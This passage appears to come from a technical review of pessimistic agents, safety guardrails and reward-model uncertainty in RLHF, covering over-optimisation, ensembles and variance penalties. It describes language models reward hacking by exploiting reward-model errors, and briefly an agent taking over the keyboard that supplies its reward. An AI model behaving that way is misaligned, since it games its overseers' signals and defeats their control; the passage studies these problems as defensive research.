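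In some cases a better prior would produce the same caution while giving up less reward. A designer who believes that unfamiliar terrain is more often ruinous than wonderful can give the ruinous candidate reward functions more probability or larger losses. The expected-reward rule then avoids lava, but evidence about a pot of gold can still change which action it selects. The designer has to state how likely and how bad the ruinous cases are, but choosing $\lambda$ and $q$ involves the same judgement less explicitly.

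### Guarantees for cautious agents

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that a sufficiently cautious agent avoids disasters that nobody specified. Their agent is unsure how the world works, including how its actions lead to rewards. It keeps just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share $\kappa$ of the posterior, then follows the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action, and is more likely to do so when, according to its beliefs, the mentor could earn much more reward than its own cautious policy.

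Let $E$ be any event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with at least the following probability, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time:

$$1-\frac{1-\kappa}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at $c_E$. If $\kappa$ is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps $\mu_E$ on its list. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so the agent either finds an action that doesn't cause $E$ or lets the mentor choose.

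The required caution can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to cover 99.99999% of its posterior. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model, which would reduce the required coverage.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. In one simple example, the agent does better than the mentor because it favours the more rewarding of two actions, while the mentor chooses between them at random. These results assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are on the agent's lists, that the rewards it actually receives always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program of limited complexity could recognise $E$. The performance results hold only in the long run,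 and the full calculation is intractable. The safety theorem also applies to every new event in the class, so it covers a cure for a disease as well as a catastrophe.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number that people type on a keyboard or their satisfaction with its work. Taking over the keyboard would be worthless if the reward is their satisfaction, so a pessimistic agent leaves it alone. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take it over to find out which of the two is its reward.

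Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the caution in a separate guardrail, which blocks any action whose probability of harm might exceed a limit. The true probability is unknown, so they look for an upper bound. Their guardrail ranks theories of the world by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts serves as the bound.

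If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is because the data come from the true theory, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior probability never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. Since $\delta P(i^*)$ is more than $\alpha$, and the combined probability of any set of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always stays on the list. The highest prediction on the list is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

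If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, a simpler bound eventually holds, and the guardrail can use only the theory that maximises posterior probability times predicted harm. Both bounds hold only if the true theory has a positive prior probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites this work and discusses a "Scientist AI" as a safer path.

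Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chose between ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. The 1,024 possible reward vectors had equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about one in 20,000.

The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward. As $\alpha$ approached 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over the posterior. The averaging guardrail also prevented all explosions when the permitted risk was low enough.

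The test favoured averaging, because the agent's list contained the true reward vector and its prior was correct. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution, compute the posterior, find the most pessimistic plausible theory, and stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk.

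## What happens when language models are optimised against uncertain reward models?

Most of the tests so far used gridworlds or simulated robots, where researchers could write down a short list of features that matter. Nobody can do this for a language model's answers, so developers instead train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to improve the language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

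The training data are comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model learns a score $r(x,y)$ for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, so that people's choices are probable under the Boltzmann formula with a rationality parameter of 1. Developers then adjust the language model's policy $\pi$, the probabilities it gives to responses, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

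The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this training. From here on, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, not the rationality parameter. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 7.4.

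Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores without further training. The language model writes $N$ responses, and a program returns the one with the highest score.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is most reliable on responses similar to the ones people compared. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, expresses the true value of a response as its score plus an error. A search for high scores also finds responses whose scores are higher than their true values.

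Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how overoptimisation develops. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

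The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score closely followed the curve

$$G(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d^2=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $d^2$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $N$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study didn't identify an explicit law for the amount of data.

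If the proxy's errors were independent, bell-shaped noise, as in the earlier examples of the optimizer's curse, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Because it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or a different cause. This matters for ensembles because averaging several reward models removes independent noise much better than it removes systematic mistakes.

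### A posterior over scores

A single reward model gives each response one number, with no indication of how reliable that number is. Researchers commonly address this by training several reward models from different random starting points and treating them as equally probable candidates. The mean and variance of their scores then approximate those of the posterior. The approximation is rough because nothing ensures that the random starting points lead to every plausible reward function in the right proportion.

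Choosing by the ensemble's average score is the expected-reward rule. The KL penalty doesn't contain $r$, so averaging the training objective over the ensemble replaces $r$ with its mean and changes nothing else. The theorem about the mean reward function also applies, because the dynamics are known (writing a word just adds it to the text) and the language model gets no new evidence about people's preferences while it writes.

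A Bayesian last layer is cheaper. A reward model usually ends by multiplying a list of features $z$ of the response by a list of weights $\theta$ and adding up the results. Researchers can keep the rest of the network fixed and compute an approximate posterior for the weights alone. In the version that *RewardUQ* (2026) uses, the score has

$$\text{mean}=\hat\theta\cdot z,\qquad \text{variance}=z^\top H^{-1}z,\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum(z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^\top$$

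where $\hat\theta$ contains the most probable weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior, and the sum runs over comparisons between a preferred response with features $z^+$ and a rejected one with features $z^-$. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and people have made 99 comparisons, each between responses that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. The diagonal entries of $H$ are then 100 and 1. A response with a value of 1 for only the first feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with a value of 1 for only the second has a standard deviation of 1. The second feature is like the lava that Alice's robot never met in training.

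The mean score under this approximation is the score from the most probable weights, so the expected-reward rule does not use the variance.

Ensembles also have the reference-point problem, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any comparison. If two members agree on every comparison but one scores everything 10 points higher, the variance of each response's score rises by 25, and the lowest score always comes from the same member. *RewardUQ* limits the problem with a training term that pulls all scores towards zero.

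*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. The choice of method mattered less than whether training started from a network that other developers had already trained as a reward model. The methods were similarly well calibrated on a standard set of comparisons, with an average gap of less than 0.1 between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. But these comparisons didn't include responses from a language model trained to score highly, which are the responses where over-optimisation causes problems.

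### Averages, minimums and variance penalties

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with ensembles of five reward models. The models shared a pretrained network and training data, and differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. Coste and colleagues compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

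With correct labels and $N$ up to 12,500, final performance under best-of-N sampling was up to about 30% better with any of the three scores than with a single reward model. With noisy labels the gain reached about 75%, but the gold score began to fall at large $N$ under the mean, though not under either cautious score. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious scores prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

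This was good early evidence for penalising uncertainty, since it compared the expected-reward rule with cautious rules on the same ensembles. However, random mislabelling doesn't favour any particular kind of answer. If annotators consistently preferred long answers, all five members would learn the same preference, and neither the minimum nor the variance would reveal it.

### One formula for all three scores

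*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, from June 2026, derives the three scores from a single expression. Let $p$ be the posterior for a response's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with any distribution $Q$ to make the expected reward lower, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

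To solve this, define $C=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and a distribution $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/C$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting these into the definition of KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log C$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$ and positive otherwise. Therefore

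$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and the cautious score is

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance-penalised score of Coste and colleagues, with a penalty coefficient of $1/(2\beta)$. The score approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary has less influence. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the exact score of a finite ensemble approaches the lowest member's score.

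Suppose four of the five reward models in an ensemble give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| $\beta$ | Exact cautious score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

With $\beta=0.1$, the Gaussian formula gives a score far below any member's score. Like other variance penalties, it can also lower the combined score when one member's score rises. If all five members score a response at 2 and one of those scores then rises to 4, the Gaussian formula at $\beta=0.5$ lowers the combined score from 2 to 1.76, while the exact formula raises it to 2.11.

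The paper also derives a score in which the uncertainty term has the opposite sign, so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. It presents this score as the Bayesian one. The derivation shifts the rewards so that none is above zero, then assumes that a response with reward $r$ is "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging this probability over the posterior, taking the log and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the score $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ in the Gaussian case.

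The added term comes from averaging exponentiated rewards, which gives high values much more weight than low ones. Bayesian beliefs about the reward don't require averaging this way. The plain expected-reward rule averages the original training objective over the posterior. This leaves the KL penalty unchanged and replaces $r$ with its mean $\mu$, so uncertainty adds no bonus or penalty.

Here are all three scores for two responses with $\beta=0.5$:

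| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Cautious score | Expected reward | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.04 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, training on the expected reward makes B about 2.2 times as likely as A. Training on the score with the bonus makes B about 15 times as likely as A, while training on the cautious score makes A about 3 times as likely as B.

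The reversal depends on $\beta$ and the variance estimate. If $\beta$ is above 1.2, the cautious score also favours B. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the typical error in a variance estimated from five ensemble members is about 71%. If the ensemble underestimates B's variance by that much, B's cautious score is 1.11, which is higher than A's. The paper uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the KL penalty, but says this is for simplicity and the two could differ. Its formula therefore doesn't establish how cautious a developer should be, and the paper doesn't test it on a language model.

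### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a different kind of penalty for best-of-N sampling. They trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for ordinary responses. The small network predicts badly on responses unlike those it trained on, so its squared error measures how unfamiliar a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward.

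They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and on the mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard. A language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 responses to each problem. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

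| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Unfamiliarity penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty clearly reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. But on the two harder sets, the best method was to ignore the reward model altogether, so those results don't show that weighing expected reward against uncertainty works.

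The small network also doesn't estimate the reward model's error, because it isn't trained on human preferences or correct answers. The penalty can therefore be small for a familiar mistake and large for an excellent but unusual answer. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which may have made it look unfamiliar. Larger predictor networks matched the reward model's features more closely, but selecting answers with them gave worse results because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well. A calibrated measure of uncertainty about the reward shouldn't get worse in this way.

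*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examined reasoning models that first learned from fixed data and then continued training on their own new responses. It found that more conservative training in the first stage, which keeps the model closer to its reference, could amplify reward hacking in the second. Developers usually assume that this makes the second stage safer.

### Bayesian reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build uncertainty into the reward model. Their model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by non-negative weights that all responses share. It learns probability distributions for both, with priors that push most values towards zero. The aim is to keep a few meaningful factors and drop accidental ones such as length. They contrast this with methods that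 add a penalty for uncertainty afterwards.

The model was less biased towards long answers than an ordinary reward model. On a test where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary model. With 40,000 training comparisons and a small base model, it predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble.

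The evidence that it produces better language models is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with it and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the original models on eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list give much smaller gains. The table shows averages recalculated from those scores.

| Language model | Before training | Best rival method | Bayesian reward model |
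|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 62.1 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The first model's gain came almost entirely from two benchmarks, one on reading comprehension and one on trivia. The second model gained 0.2 points overall but lost nearly 12 on a test of common-sense reasoning. In a blind test on 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained Llama 3.1 model in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%. This suggests that training improved the answers, but the experts compared the trained model only with the original, so an ordinary reward model might have done the same.

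The experiments also don't separate the effect of the posterior from that of the priors. A prior that removes the reward for length changes the mean score, so even without a penalty, it can help a language model that follows the expected-reward rule.

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that reads example comparisons and outputs a distribution for the probability $q$ that a person prefers one response to another. Adding examples raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. During training, a penalty with weight $w$ keeps the distribution close to a uniform prior. For each observed preference, the loss is lowest when the mean of $q$ is

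$$\frac{1+1/w}{2+1/w}$$

With $w=1$ this is 2/3, the same as Bayes' rule gives after one observation. With $w=0.1$ it is 11/12, as if the person had made the same choice ten times. The value is always below 1, which the paper presents as a guarantee against over-optimisation. This prevents the ideal reward model from being certain, but the limit depends on $w$, which the developer chooses. A language model can still exploit a response to which the reward model wrongly assigns a 90% chance of winning.

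### Discounting rewards when annotators disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, presents a method meant for human feedback, but tests it on gridworlds and simulated walking robots instead of language models. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and also receives noisy reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It chooses actions by the score

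$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\,\sigma_m+b\,\sigma_h)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement between the agent's own estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement between annotators, and $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the discount.

In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, this agent entered traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 93.6% less often than a standard learner, which entered them about 4,290 times. But its average reward was only 1.23, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 10. An agent can avoid traps without completing its task, so the trap count alone doesn't show that the method balanced the two well.

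The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the estimates or the annotators disagree most. If all three annotators liked the trap equally, $\sigma_h$ would be zero there. The formula also fails for negative values. An action worth −4 with enough uncertainty to double the denominator scores −2, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to be worth −3. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this, but Singha chose division because it never turns a positive score into a negative one.

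### When every member is wrong together

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in their final training. Separate pretraining worked better, and both kinds of ensemble did better than a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. When the members share a bias, the language model approaches the best policy for the biased mean reward as the ensemble grows.

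The arithmetic of averages shows why extra members stop helping. If $J$ reward models each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, but a hundred reduce it only to 50.5%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that panels of four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

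Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores can't reveal a shared error. Suppose five reward models all give a wrong answer 2 points more than it deserves. They would give the same scores to an answer that deserved those 2 points. In both cases, the variance is the same, and the mean, the minimum and the cautious score all rise by 2, so no rule that uses only the ensemble's scores can distinguish the two answers. Even when members do disagree, their disagreement may be a poor guide to accuracy. They cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found that estimated uncertainty in language reward models was only weakly related to their error.

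A measure of unfamiliarity can catch some shared errors because it doesn't rely on disagreement. This may be why Yu and colleagues' penalty held up on BigBench-Hard when the reward model failed. But such a measure only catches shared errors that affect unusual responses. A tendency to overrate long answers, learned from ordinary training data, could affect familiar responses too.

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to pick one of 32 answers to each GSM8K problem. The language model was small and produced at least one correct answer for only 44 of the 120 test problems.

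| Rule | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Method that estimates common influences on the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on how the errors vary together | 13 |

The cautious rules beat the mean by one problem, which could easily be chance. Five reward models did about 3 percentage points better than one, averaged over every possible panel. The test gives no reliable evidence that penalties help, but it is too small to rule out a useful benefit.

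Measuring the errors that all ensemble members share requires an outside standard, such as a program that checks the final answer. Even a strong language model is an unreliable judge, because its own mistakes look just like shared errors. Afrin and Shihab show how to correct for this with two judges whose mistakes are unrelated. They used this approach to calculate an upper limit on how much a search could exploit the ensemble's errors on GSM8K, but the limit was too high to be informative because they had 80 pairs of answers and needed about 100,000.
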